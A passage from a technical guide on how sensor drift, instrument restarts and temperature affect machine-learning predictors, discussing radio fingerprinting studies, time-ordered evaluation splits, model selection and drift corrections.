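A larger circuit gives the classifier more error rates, so a change in a few of them is less likely to alter its answer. Size can't fully explain the stability, because the circuit that ran on Belem and Quito also had four qubits, though only two were measured. The kind of error may matter as well. The evidence for stability is also limited, even with 12 days of data, because each batch contained only one full set of measurements per machine. A small drop in accuracy on the larger circuits would therefore have been hard to detect.

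These results are compatible if elapsed time does not itself lower accuracy. Accuracy changes with elapsed time because temperature changes, membranes foul and technicians recalibrate, none of which happens at a steady rate. Some of these changes also reverse, so a predictor trained on a cold day could fail in summer and work again the next winter.

A decay curve therefore reflects the conditions during the period when it was measured. Marking those conditions on the curve, including restarts, recalibrations and temperature, is more useful than extending a fitted line past the last point. Twelve days of ordinary running are poor evidence about the day after a restart, as the repeatedly warmed and cooled qubits showed.

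## Finding out what changed between training and test

A chronological test can show that a predictor fails on later data, but it doesn't identify the cause. Between the two periods, someone may have restarted the instrument, moved it or replaced a part, and the room has probably become warmer or colder. The accuracy that retraining would recover reflects the combined effect of these changes, but their remedies differ. If restarts cause the failure, collecting training data across many restarts may fix it. If temperature is the cause, adding a thermometer might be enough.

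An evaluator can use two kinds of comparison to separate the effect of a changed condition from the effect of time. The first changes one condition while holding time nearly fixed. For example, the evaluator records data, restarts the instrument, and records again a minute later. If accuracy drops, a restart is enough to cause a drop. The second lets time pass without changing the condition, for example by leaving the instrument running for three days between recordings. If accuracy stays high, three days of running are not enough to cause a drop. The evaluator needs both results to single out the restart, because restarting and waiting could each lower accuracy.

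Radio fingerprinting is a good example because researchers favoured one explanation for its failures, and later experiments revealed several others.

### Three places where a radio signal can change

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter from small imperfections in its signal. No two radios leave the factory exactly alike: one has an oscillator that runs slightly fast, another an amplifier that distorts strong signals a little more. A receiver could use such differences to check which device sent a message, without any cryptography. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, write the received signal as

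$$y = G\bigl(h * F_k(x)\bigr) + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the ideal signal and $F_k$ is the distortion that transmitter $k$ adds. The channel $h$ describes the direct path and the echoes between the two antennas, and the operation $*$ adds those echoes to the signal. $G$ is the receiver's distortion. The predictor gets $y$ and has to output $k$. It can learn anything that stays constant in $h$ or $G$ during training, and a later change in $F_k$, $h$ or $G$ can cause errors.

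Most researchers blamed the channel, $h$, for the drop in accuracy. Aziz, Huso and colleagues (2026) reviewed 276 papers in *The Chronicles of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*. They found that early neural networks often scored above 99%, but that the training and test data came from the same place, day and receiver. In 2020, Al-Shawabka and colleagues showed that accuracy fell sharply when the channel changed. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the networks had largely memorised the channel.

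That may well be right for many of those networks, but more than the channel changes from one day to the next. In the 2020 experiments, accuracy also varied from day to day for radios connected by cable, which echoes in the air can't explain.

### A cable in place of the air

AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, followed up this clue using seven USRP X310 radios, six as transmitters and one as the receiver. The X310 is a software-defined radio, in which programmable components replace many fixed circuits and researchers can access the raw signal. A cable between transmitter and receiver kept $h$ nearly constant. All the transmitters sent the same message, and a 50-layer neural network had to identify the transmitter from the raw samples, a task on which guessing would be 16.7% accurate.

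One dataset contained 13 runs collected over three days. Each run contained a five-minute recording from every transmitter, and both radios were restarted after each recording. Training used 1 to 12 randomly chosen runs and testing used another run, with 20 repetitions for each training size. Accuracy averaged roughly 30 to 60%, and adding more runs didn't raise it.

For the other dataset, each transmitter sent continuously for three days, which took 18 days in all. AlHazbi and colleagues cut each recording into ten chunks, trained on randomly chosen chunks and tested on another. Only about 1% of the samples were misclassified.

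They also report that prediction fails even between recordings made back to back if a restart separates them. The evidence for this is a little indirect. When 12 of the 13 runs were used for training, the remaining run always had a neighbour from the same day in the training set, yet accuracy was still low. The recordings were also not quite back to back, because each run cycles through all six transmitters, so recordings of the same transmitter started about half an hour apart. Even so, a half-hour gap with a restart reduced accuracy far more than a gap of days without one.

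AlHazbi and colleagues conclude that restarting is the main cause of the day-to-day loss, though they accept that the channel contributes. In one of their wireless recordings, a person walking past changed the pattern of the received samples almost beyond recognition, and the pattern then returned to its earlier shape.

The failure after a restart also depends on the predictor's input. AlHazbi and colleagues took 100,000 samples at a time, divided the plane in which they lie into a 224 by 224 grid, and counted the samples in each tile. They used the counts as the colours of an image, which the network classified. This averages out much of the noise. In the test with the cable, restarts between recordings and five training runs, accuracy was above 90% with these images, compared with about 35% with raw samples.

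They then repeated the comparison over the air, with the radios ten metres apart in a house, no line of sight, and two people walking about. With a large training set, using images instead of raw samples raised average accuracy from about 45% to about 85%. So restarts don't erase the differences between transmitters. The network trained on raw samples had either relied on features that changed after a restart or failed to find the ones that stayed the same.

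Individual results for raw samples over the air varied by about 60 points, and some exceeded 80%. Someone who ran a single split could easily have concluded that restarts were harmless.

### One recording per transmitter

The two cable datasets differ in more than the restarts:

| | Restarts | No restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings per transmitter | 13, of five minutes each | 1, of three days |
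| Order of collection | All six transmitters in every run | One transmitter after another |
| Samples per second | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Test data | A recording not used in training | A chunk of a recording used in training |
| Accuracy on raw samples | 30–60% | About 99% |

The first row is a problem for an experiment meant to isolate a cause. In the uninterrupted dataset, each transmitter had a single session of its own, so the label is confounded with the session. The network could have relied on the receiver's starting state, for instance, or on the room temperature that week.

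The same fault affects radio detection of drones. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate* (2026) notes that public drone datasets often consist of a few long recordings cut into many short segments. According to its theoretical analysis, accuracy on a random split of the segments approaches 100% when there are few recordings relative to the number of features, because the predictor can memorise the recordings. A detector could then score 99% on the benchmark but perform near chance in a new place.

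The random choice of chunks probably contributed little to the near-perfect score on the X310 recordings. Each chunk covers 7.2 hours, and two chunks picked at random from the ten start 26 hours apart on average. Accuracy was close to 100% even with one training chunk per transmitter. With that spacing and a single training chunk, very few test samples could have had a near-copy in the training set. Training only on earlier chunks would be a cleaner test, but each transmitter would still have only one session.

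Even if this objection is right, the channel isn't the sole explanation, because the low scores after restarts came from recordings made over a cable and don't depend on the uninterrupted recordings. The objection does leave it unclear whether what stayed constant for three days was the transmitter's fingerprint or a session signature to which the transmitter contributed little.

AlHazbi and colleagues could check this without new recordings by using a variant of the block-label test for EEG. The restart dataset contains 13 recordings of each transmitter. They could take six recordings of the *same* transmitter, label them as six different radios, split each into training and test parts, and measure how well the network tells them apart. A score near 100% would show that the network can distinguish sessions of a single radio, so the original score would not be evidence of a stable fingerprint.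 A score near chance (16.7%) would make session recognition an unlikely explanation, at least over five minutes.

New recordings could settle the matter with a design that crosses restarts with elapsed time:

1. Leave all six transmitters running and connect them by cable to one receiver through a switch. Record a short stretch from each in shuffled order. Change which transmitter uses which port from one recording to the next, since the predictor could otherwise learn the port.
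2. Wait, then record all six again without restarting anything.
3. Restart the radios and immediately record all six a third time.
4. Repeat the whole round many times, with a wait of a few minutes in half of the rounds and three days in the other half.
5. Train on each round's first recording and test on its second and third.

The second and third recordings come at almost the same time after training, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the restart. Comparing accuracy on the second recordings from short and long rounds measures the effect of time without a restart. If AlHazbi and colleagues are right, accuracy will be near 100% on the second recording after either wait and much lower on the third. If days of running cause the loss of accuracy, accuracy on the second recording will be lower in long rounds than in short ones.

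This design removes the confounding because every recording contains all six transmitters. However, a transmitter may enter an arbitrary state when it starts, and that state could be confused with its hardware because both stay constant until the next restart. Restarting only the transmitters in some rounds and only the receiver in others would show how much of the loss comes from each.

### What a restart changes

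Switching a radio off and on interrupts the power, lets the components cool and reloads the firmware. AlHazbi and colleagues suspected the software initialisation, and two later studies by members of the same group narrowed the cause down.

In *Shifting Signatures*, Irfan, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2025) reloaded the firmware of an X310 transmitter without cutting the power. The fingerprint still changed, so a change requires neither cooling nor a loss of power. They found that one radio has several fingerprints that form clusters, and that whether the fingerprint changes at a reload depends on chance, not on elapsed time. This supports the claim that restarts matter. It also strengthens the objection to the near-perfect score, because sessions of the same radio can differ enough for a network to tell them apart.

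Aziz and colleagues say these changes occur at every new communication session. An evaluator should therefore log every restart of the recording program, even if the radio stays on.

Two separate radios each keep their own time, so the receiver has to estimate the transmitter's phase and timing from the signal, and small errors remain. To remove these errors, the suspected cause of the changes after a reload, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2026) synchronised the transmitter and receiver externally in *Beyond Static Signatures*. The changes disappeared. They therefore attribute the changes to the estimation errors and not to any alteration of the hardware. In the equation, $F_k$ may be stable while the match between transmitter and receiver shifts.

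If an effect disappears when you remove a suspected cause, that is strong evidence for the cause, even if removing it isn't a practical remedy. Aziz and colleagues note that an external clock is impractical for wireless devices in the field, but it works well as a laboratory test.

In the synchronisation study, only some devices changed, and those switched between two persistent states. These states alone could not produce the near-perfect score, because if six recordings differed only in a state with two possible values, a predictor could get at most two of the six right, or 33%. Other differences between the sessions, or genuine differences between the transmitters, would have to account for the rest of the score. I suspect both contributed, but no published score separates them.

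All of this evidence comes from software-defined radios. Ordinary chips in phones and sensors may behave differently after a restart, though many studies of these chips use a software-defined radio as the receiver.

### Warm-up and temperature

A device that has just started is also cold. *On the Impact of the Hardware Warm-Up Time on Deep Learning-Based RF* (2023) describes a predictor trained to identify 15 small Wi-Fi devices from signals sent about 12 minutes after power-on. When it was tested on signals sent just after power-on, its accuracy averaged about 30% over the air and 20% by cable, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Accuracy was no better by cable, which removes the wireless channel, so the channel did not cause most of the loss.

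The training data was collected after the test data, but comparing the two periods can still identify a cause because they differ in little besides warm-up.

Other experimenters can remove the problem by waiting. For the datasets in Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui (2024), *Release Note*, recording started 12 minutes after each device was switched on, so any remaining difference between days must have another cause. But the datasets can't be used to test a predictor on a device that wakes up, sends one message and goes back to sleep.

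Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*, varied temperature and location separately. Twelve Bluetooth devices measured their own temperature and sent it with each message. The devices warmed from about 30 °C to 56 °C in the first five minutes and then stayed nearly constant. Albousayri and Hamdaoui trained the predictor on data from the first three minutes, at 30 to 52 °C, and tested it on each later minute up to minute 20.

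They repeated the recordings over a clear path of 1.5 metres, over the same distance with a piece of metal in the way, and over a clear path of 7.5 metres in a room with strong echoes. Moving the devices at a constant temperature lowered accuracy slightly, but changing the temperature without moving them lowered it much more.

The table gives approximate accuracies on warm devices for predictors trained on the clear 1.5-metre path.

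| Input to the predictor | Same path | Metal in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | 40% | 20% |
| Signal with the frequency offset removed | 90% | 60% |
| Signal and temperature | 97% | 92% |

The frequency offset, the small difference in frequency between the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators, changed with temperature in the same way in every location. On the unchanged path, removing it recovered about 50 of the 57 points between the worst and best predictors, so most of the damage from warming up probably came through this feature.

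The channel's effect depends on the predictor's inputs. Putting metal in the way lowered performance by 20 points with the signal alone, by 30 with the offset removed and by only 5 with temperature as an input. Causes interact, so no fixed share of the loss can be attributed to the channel. Similarly, in the worked examples, a rise in noise changed how much a shifted offset lowered performance.

In the recordings, temperature and accuracy hardly changed from minute 10 to minute 20, so ten more minutes of running did not by themselves reduce accuracy. Temperature might still be a proxy for something else that settles during warm-up. Heating a device from outside after it has settled would separate the effects of the two.

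I would want one more control before crediting temperature with the full improvement. If each chip settles at its own typical temperature, the thermometer reading could help identify the chip directly. A predictor trained on temperature alone would show how well temperature identifies the chip.

Each location's recordings began with a fresh power-on, so the 92% was measured after both a change of channel and a restart of the transmitters. Together, these caused a loss of at most about 5 points, if neither masked the other. AlHazbi and colleagues saw a much larger loss, but their radios, receiver and network were all different, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the Bluetooth system more robust.

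### The same transmitters through two receivers

The remaining possible cause is $G$. Shen and colleagues recorded ten transmitters from one metre away with a cheap receiver (an RTL-SDR) and a better one (a USRP N210). For each receiver, they trained a network on the first day and tested it on four consecutive days. Accuracy hardly changed with the N210, but with the RTL-SDR it was more than 40 points lower on days two, three and four.

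The transmitters and the room were the same, so Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to unstable hardware in the cheap receiver. This is the most likely explanation, but a poor receiver could also leave the network with less margin for error, so that a small change in the transmitters, which both receivers picked up, caused mistakes with only one.

The loss was present on day two and persisted, which looks more like a jump than slow drift. If someone restarted the receivers overnight, that could be the cause, with the RTL-SDR being more sensitive to restarts. Leaving it running for four days would test this, and so would restarting it several times on the first day.

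To test the receiver by itself, an evaluator can feed it the same signal from a stable generator on every date, much as one would check a scale with a steel weight. If the output changes, the receiver has changed. The test doesn't involve a predictor, so the question of margins doesn't arise.

Replacing the receiver shows how much of $G$ a network has learned. A network trained with one RTL-SDR scored about 20% on signals captured with a USRP B200, some 70 points lower than with its original receiver. A network trained with one N210 worked well with a second N210 but lost accuracy with other models. A loss of accuracy after a swap shows that the predictor depends on the receiver, but it can't show that a given receiver drifted, because two units can differ even if neither changes over time.

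### Choosing the comparison

The same approach works for other instruments. For the two quantum computers whose predictor lost accuracy and then recovered, an evaluator could compare runs from just before and just after a calibration with runs equally far apart in time that have no calibration between them. With EEG, removing the electrodes and refitting them after ten minutes would separate the effect of electrode position from the effect of days passing.

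Each comparison needs several restarts or refittings. The table lists the main comparisons for radios. If a condition can't be held fixed, the evaluator can still record it and compare examples in which it was similar.

| Condition varied | Conditions held fixed | Cause tested |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the antennas or objects nearby | Radios, session, temperature | Channel |
| Restart or no restart | Cable, elapsed time, temperature | Start-up state |
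| External synchronisation on or off | Cable, radios, number of restarts | Leftover phase and timing errors |
| Minutes or days elapsed | Cable, session, temperature | Slow drift |
| Device temperature | Location, session, time since power-on | Heating and cooling |
| Date, with a stable signal generator as the source | Cable, receiver settings, temperature | Receiver drift |

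## Choosing a predictor when the ranking depends on the split

An evaluator often has several candidate predictors and wants the one that will do best on next month's readings. The best model on a random pooled split may not be the best on later data, because some models can make more use than others of noise specific to a period. The split would still rank the candidates correctly if it raised all their scores by the same amount.

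### How shuffling can reward the wrong model

Example D extends example A. The offset is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second, and the evaluator pools equal amounts of data from both. A second channel records the voltage of the sensor's heater, which is unrelated to leaks but differs between the periods.

One candidate uses a single threshold of 1.5, estimated from the pooled data, regardless of the heater voltage. The other, more flexible candidate uses the heater voltage to identify the period and applies a threshold of 1 in the first period and 2 in the second.

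| Test data | Single threshold | Threshold chosen by heater voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Random pooled split | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| Next period, offset 0.5 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| Next period, offset 2, heater as in the second period | 65.1% | 73.9% |
| Next period, offset 2, heater as in the first period | 65.1% | 57.9% |

The flexible model is better on the two periods it was trained on. Its accuracy on a new period depends on which of those two had the more similar heater voltage, and a shuffled test can't measure that.

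*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* reports a similar result for phones carried through two old mines. A recurrent neural network, which reads a signal one step at a time, had to identify the stretch of gallery from the phone's magnetic sensor. The researchers trained 112 configurations of the network under three splits. Median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 with one phone held out, and 0.532 with one phone and one person held out.

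The random split was also a poor guide to which configuration to choose. Rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the configurations in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. It was about 0.3 between the random split and the two harder tests, but that came entirely from 16 configurations that failed on every test. Without them it was close to zero. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the rank correlation was −0.56 with the new-phone test and −0.65 with the new-person test, so configurations that scored higher on the random split tended to score lower on the harder tests.

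Some configurations also used the phone's tilt and heading. These probably worked like the heater voltage, because they depend on how a particular person holds a particular phone. In one mine, adding them to the three components of the magnetic field raised the random-split score by a median of 0.010, but lowered the score by 0.202 on a new phone and by 0.174 with a new person.

The researchers returned to the other mine after 34 months with a new phone and a person whose data had not been used for training. The old networks had a median precision of 0.422 without tilt and heading as inputs and 0.340 with them. The phone, person and date all changed together, so this doesn't isolate the effect of time. Tilt and heading did help networks whose only other input was field strength.

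### What AUC measures, and a kind of drift it misses

The next benchmark reports AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a positive example above a negative one, as in the *Wild-Time* results for hospital deaths. (The name is short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.) Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score}_+ > \text{score}_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{score}_+ = \text{score}_-)$$

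Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means the predictor systematically ranks negatives above positives. AUC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how common the positive class is, which makes it popular in medicine.

AUC doesn't use a threshold, which is a drawback when the offset drifts. In example A, AUC is 0.921 in both periods because adding 1 to every reading leaves their order unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold falls from 84.1% to 73.9%. AUC falls to 0.827 in example B, where the noise grows. A test period that mixes offsets of 0 and 1 would also lower AUC, to about 0.90. A small drop in AUC can therefore accompany a large drop in accuracy at the old threshold.

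### Ten methods on 1,234 breath samples

*Breath-Dx* (Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for detecting disease with an electronic nose. The researchers collected one breath sample from each of 1,234 people over 13 weeks, and a chip with 17 metal-oxide channels recorded each sample for about 15 minutes. The participants were 256 healthy volunteers and eight groups of patients, and each task was to distinguish one of these nine groups from the rest.

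For each task, the study held out certain weeks for testing and reported an average fall in AUC of 0.05 to 0.12 compared with random splits. The table gives each method's average AUC on the held-out weeks across the nine tasks. The published ranking omits the methods in the first and third rows, whose averages come from the study's results for each disease.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Age and gender only, no breath data | 0.681 |
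| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.598 |
| Logistic regression, a linear baseline | 0.575 |
| Graphormer, a network that models relations between channels | 0.556 |
| ResNet18, an image network | 0.551 |
| HistGradientBoost, boosted trees | 0.549 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 0.549 |
| CNN, a small convolutional network | 0.544 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 0.541 |
| TS2Vec, which learns general features of time series | 0.529 |
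| InceptionTime, a set of convolutional networks | 0.527 |
| Random forest | 0.523 |

(Boosted trees are many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before.)

The linear baseline beat nine of the ten methods on average, and had the highest AUC of any breath-based method for healthy volunteers, gastritis and tuberculosis. For liver disease, however, its AUC was 0.302, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. A relation between signal and disease that reversed between the training and test weeks would produce such a low AUC, and drift combined with uneven recruitment could cause that reversal. The baseline used the raw signals from all 17 channels, while most of the other methods used processed features, so the ranking compares whole pipelines and not just algorithms.

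Age and gender did better still, mostly because of two tasks. Alone, they gave an AUC of 0.935 for identifying the healthy volunteers, who were much younger than most patients, and 0.923 for identifying tuberculosis. On six of the nine tasks, at least one breath-based method did better than age and gender.

The ranking of the methods varied greatly by disease. InceptionTime was best for lung cancer, at 0.746, but second to last of the ten overall. Graphormer reached 0.767 on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) but averaged only 0.529 on the other eight tasks. LSTM was in the top three for five tasks, so Poddiakov and colleagues reasonably call it the most consistent.

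The study gives random-split scores for only four pairs of method and disease. In each pair, the method was the best of the ten for that disease on the held-out weeks, where it scored 0.053 to 0.074 lower than on the random split. This is good evidence that random splits inflate these predictors' scores, but without random-split scores for the other methods, we can't tell how the ten would rank on a random split or whether the best method would change.

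### Which weeks came first

The splits keep training and test weeks apart, but mostly don't put them in chronological order.

| Task | Test weeks | Training weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, gastritis | 1–3 | All later |
| Liver disease | 2–4 | Before and after |
| Hepatitis | 2, 3, 10 | Before, between and after |
| Kidney failure | 2–4, 10 | Before, between and after |
| COPD | 5–7, 11 | Before, between and after |
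| Lung cancer | 8–10 | Before and after |
| Healthy volunteers | 9–11 | Before and after |
| Tuberculosis | 13 | All earlier |

Only the tuberculosis task trains on earlier weeks and tests on later ones. For diabetes and gastritis, all the training weeks come after the test weeks. The other tasks train on weeks both before and after at least some of their test weeks, which can make steady drift look harmless, as happened with the Same/Other/All procedure when the test period was in the middle. The results measure how well a predictor transfers between weeks, but its accuracy next month could be lower.

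The tuberculosis task has a different problem because disease, site and time changed together. In weeks 1 to 11, the study ran at a general clinical institute that enrolled no tuberculosis patients. In weeks 12 and 13, it ran at a tuberculosis institute and included only tuberculosis patients and healthy volunteers. Every positive training example comes from week 12 at the second site, while most negative ones come from the first site, so a predictor can do well in training by distinguishing the sites.

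That trick doesn't work in week 13, when everyone comes from the same site. This may be why none of the ten methods scored above 0.600. Poddiakov and colleagues suggest instead that treatment had made the patients' breath more normal. Both explanations could be true. Researchers could settle the question by recruiting tuberculosis patients and other patients at both sites in the same weeks, but not by splitting these recordings in a different way.

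Picking the best method for each disease by its score on the test weeks also makes the reported score too optimistic. If ten methods were equally good and their scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would on average be 0.046 too high. The evaluator should choose the method on one set of weeks and report its score on another.

### Tables of features, and the trouble with looking up old examples

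Many sensor pipelines reduce each recording to a row of features, so their data becomes tabular. Researchers who compare tabular models have studied the effect of time-ordered splits in more detail than most sensor researchers, though mainly on business data.

Much of this work started with *TabReD*, by Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024). They reviewed 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks. Of these, 53 had no other faults and might drift over time, but only 15 of the 53 had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split. They then assembled eight datasets with timestamps, on subjects such as insurance, house prices, delivery times and weather.

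To measure the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-ordered splits and three shuffled ones of the same sizes, and trained four kinds of model on each. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on the time-ordered splits. They suggest that boosted trees may exploit time-based leakage when the data are shuffled. Boosted trees still ranked near the top in their main comparison, which used only time-ordered splits, along with simple neural networks that encode each number as several features.

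Retrieval-based models, which predict by combining the labels of similar training examples, did less well than on earlier benchmarks. In example A, most old readings of 1.5 came from leaks. After the offset rises by 1, most readings of 1.5 occur when there is no leak, but the nearest stored examples are still labeled "leak". *TabDivER* (2026) calls this problem retrieval drift. On a shuffled split, many of the nearest examples would come from the same period as the test reading and have the right label.

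A linear model ranked last on average, but its error on house prices was 0.251, lower than the 0.282 and 0.259 of the two retrieval-based models. Without the linear model, the comparison would not have shown that these more elaborate methods did worse than a straight-line fit.

### Changing only the data before the cut

Cai and Ye (2025) repeated the comparison on the same eight datasets in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, and the performance of retrieval-based models again dropped the most. They suspected that part of the drop came from how Rubachev and colleagues had divided the data from before the cut, with the oldest examples for training and the newest for validation.

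Cai and Ye kept the test period unchanged and randomly split the earlier data into training and validation sets. Scores on the later test data improved by an average of 2.17%, measured as a rise in AUC or a fall in typical error. Unlike a random pooled split, this method keeps the test data out of the shuffle.

They traced the gain to two causes. The first is training lag. If the newest data are used only for validation, the model never learns from them. Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the same validation and test examples, improved scores by 1.62% on average for three representative models, and by 2.19% for the retrieval-based one. The second cause is that validation data very close in time to the training data make the task look easier than the test. Making the gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and test improved scores by 0.59%.

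Cai and Ye then tried training on the newest data and validating on the *oldest*. This gave almost the same average gain as the random division, 2.18%, and the results varied less. The method assumes that data change about as much going backwards in time as going forwards. It worked less well where examples were unevenly spread over time, and a recent instrument restart would also break the assumption.

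The ranking also changed, even though the test data were the same. With the random division, TabM, an ensemble of neural networks, had the best average rank of the 11 methods, at 2.75. With validation on the oldest data, CatBoost ranked best, at 2.13, and TabM fell to 4.00.

These results count against validating on the latest part of the training period only if the evaluator skips the final retraining on everything before the cut. Validation data often determine when to stop training a neural network, but none remain for the final run, so the evaluator can reuse the number of training steps that worked best in validation.

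Cai and Ye also gave three of the models the date as an input. A plain timestamp made scores slightly worse, while waves with daily, weekly, monthly and yearly periods improved them by 0.54% on average. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), a method that adjusts each feature according to the date improved a plain neural network by 2.09% and other models by less. Using the date can help with recurring changes, but not with a restart.

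Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports the best overall results on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes time-ordered splits, but tuned ensembles of simple neural networks still lead on the time-ordered datasets. Those datasets also tend to be larger. On time-ordered datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals, so its weaker results on time-ordered data may be partly due to dataset size.

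### The model that loses least may still be worse

*Drift Happens*, the July 2026 comparison of neural network designs, used yearbook portraits, Amazon reviews and research abstracts. None of these are instrument readings in the sense used here, so its ranking of the designs may not hold for sensors. It is more useful as a warning about choosing a model by how little accuracy it loses on later data.

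On the portraits, convolutional networks lost the most accuracy on later years. A small fully connected network lost the least.

| Model | Same period | Later years | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| Small fully connected network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |

The study concludes that the features that make a model accurate in one period are often the first to go out of date. That is plausible, but the convolutional network was still almost 17 points more accurate on later years. The small network also had less room to fall because its accuracy started closer to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. It lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, and the convolutional network lost 32%. Someone who needs a predictor for later data should compare accuracy on later data and use the size of the drop in accuracy to decide how often to retrain.

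The ranking also depended on the cut date. On Amazon reviews, one recurrent network ranked 13th out of 19 on later reviews when its training data ended in the first half of 2014, and first when the data ended in the first half of 2020. It had much more training data by then, so both the amount and the date of the data could have contributed.

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that, for models that predict clicks on advertisements, a random split raised AUC by about 0.014 compared with one cut date and by practically nothing compared with another. In *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), a study of how posts and papers spread, enforcing time order changed which model ranked first on one of four datasets and swapped second and third place on the other three. Rankings can also depend on the choice of test examples. In *Time to Split* (2025), one recommender went from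 first to last when the researchers changed which of each user's later actions it had to predict.

### Equal errors, different thermometers

Two predictors can have nearly equal scores on later data and still give different readings. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from chemical sensors. Both models used absolute and relative humidity. Model A also used the sensors meant for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B also used those meant for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Training used the first 60% of the record and testing used the last 20%, with a gap between them.

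The models had similar squared errors in both periods, and adding random noise to the inputs raised their errors by similar amounts. They were also about equally well calibrated, meaning their prediction intervals contained the true temperature about equally often. But on the later data, the difference between their predictions changed systematically with the true temperature.

For example, suppose model A predicts 9° on a 10° day and 31° on a 30° day, while model B predicts 11° and 29°. Both models are off by one degree each day, so their squared errors are identical. But the predicted difference between the two days is 22° for A and 18° for B.

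This pattern can't occur on the data used to fit the models. In a least-squares fit, the slope of the predictions against the true values equals the share of variance the model explains, so two models with equal training errors have equal slopes. The slopes can differ later if the gains of the models' sensors drift by different amounts. Žliobaitė's published code calculates the disagreement only for the later period. Plotting the disagreement for the training period too would show how much of it came from the change over time, since a curved disagreement could already have been present then.

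Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability, meaning that predictors that are all acceptable under the same training procedure should give approximately the same reading for the same observation. Testing a single trained model can't establish this, because stability is a relation between models. Comparing two models on one split of one dataset is enough to show that similar scores don't guarantee stability, but not how often stability fails.

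Two accurate models can disagree only by a limited amount. If each has a root-mean-square error of 1° on some set of readings, their root-mean-square disagreement on that set is at most 2°. The problem is therefore most serious when someone wants to detect differences smaller than the models' own errors.

Stability matters when people use the output as a measurement. If a city replaces model A with model B in January, its records may show a seasonal change that the software caused. Comparisons between two sites that run different models have the same problem. Stability matters much less when only the decision counts. If both models raise the alarm on the same days, a two-degree disagreement on mild days does no harm. Žliobaitė accepts that an unstable model can still be very good for prediction, ranking or decisions.

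Žliobaitė also argues that disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong. With a reference thermometer, the evaluator can find out by plotting each model's error against the true temperature. The plot is worth making even for a single model, because an average error hides how the error varies with temperature.

### A rule for choosing

The following procedure puts the candidates through something close to ordinary use, and keeps the final test period out of the choice:

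1. Set aside the newest period for one final test.
2. List the candidates, including a linear model or a single threshold. Add a predictor that gets no sensor readings at all, only facts such as age or site.
3. Choose several cut dates in the remaining data, as for a rolling-origin test.
4. At each cut, validate every candidate on the latest part of the earlier data, retrain it, and score it on the period that follows.
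5. Compare the candidates on the same examples at each cut, using the measure that matters in use. If the predictor will have a fixed threshold, that means accuracy at that threshold as well as AUC.
6. Train the leading candidates several times, because one run can be misleading.
7. Prefer the simple baseline unless a more complex model beats it at most cuts, by more than the variation between training runs.
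8. If people will use the output as a measurement, compare the readings of the closest candidates across the whole range of values, and favour a model whose readings change little when it is retrained.
9. Retrain the chosen predictor on everything before the final test period and score it there once.

Choosing the predictor with the best average score across cuts is reasonable if occasional bad months are tolerable. If one bad month would be dangerous, it is better to compare each predictor's worst score, though with only five or six cuts that score may depend on a single restart.

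Repeated training can matter as much as the choice of model. One configuration in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* had a mean precision of 0.325, about 30 times chance. But in 34 of its 77 training runs, the network collapsed and gave the same location for every reading. An evaluator who trained it only once would have had a 44% chance of getting a useless predictor, and otherwise would not have seen that training could fail.

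## Correcting for drift and testing the correction

A more robust predictor limits the damage from drift. Analysts can often also remove some of the drift from the readings or adjust the predictor to it. The main corrections differ in what data they require from the new period and in which effects of drift they can undo.

| Correction | What it needs from the new period | Drift it can remove |
|---|---|---|
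| Subtract a baseline | Readings taken when $s$ is zero | Changed offset |
| Rescale against references | Readings at two known values of $s$ | Changed offset and gain |
| Train on many sessions | Nothing | Changes like those between the training sessions |
| Give old data less weight, or drop it | Recent labelled readings | Outdated links between readings and labels |
| Align new readings with old ones | Readings without labels | Shifts of the whole distribution, if the mix of cases is unchanged |
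| Refit the predictor | A few labelled readings | Any change that leaves the classes distinguishable |

### Baselines and reference readings

In the measurement equation, a reading is $a s + b$ plus noise. A baseline reading $x_0$, taken when $s$ is zero, contains only the offset and some noise of its own, so

$$x - x_0 = a s + (\text{noise} - \text{noise}_0)$$

Subtracting the baseline removes the offset but adds the baseline's noise to that of the reading. If the baseline is the average of $n$ independent readings, each with noise spread $\sigma$, the corrected reading has a noise spread of $\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, which is always larger than $\sigma$.

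Rescaling needs a second reference reading $x_r$ at a known value $r$, such as a gas of certified concentration. If both references are precise,

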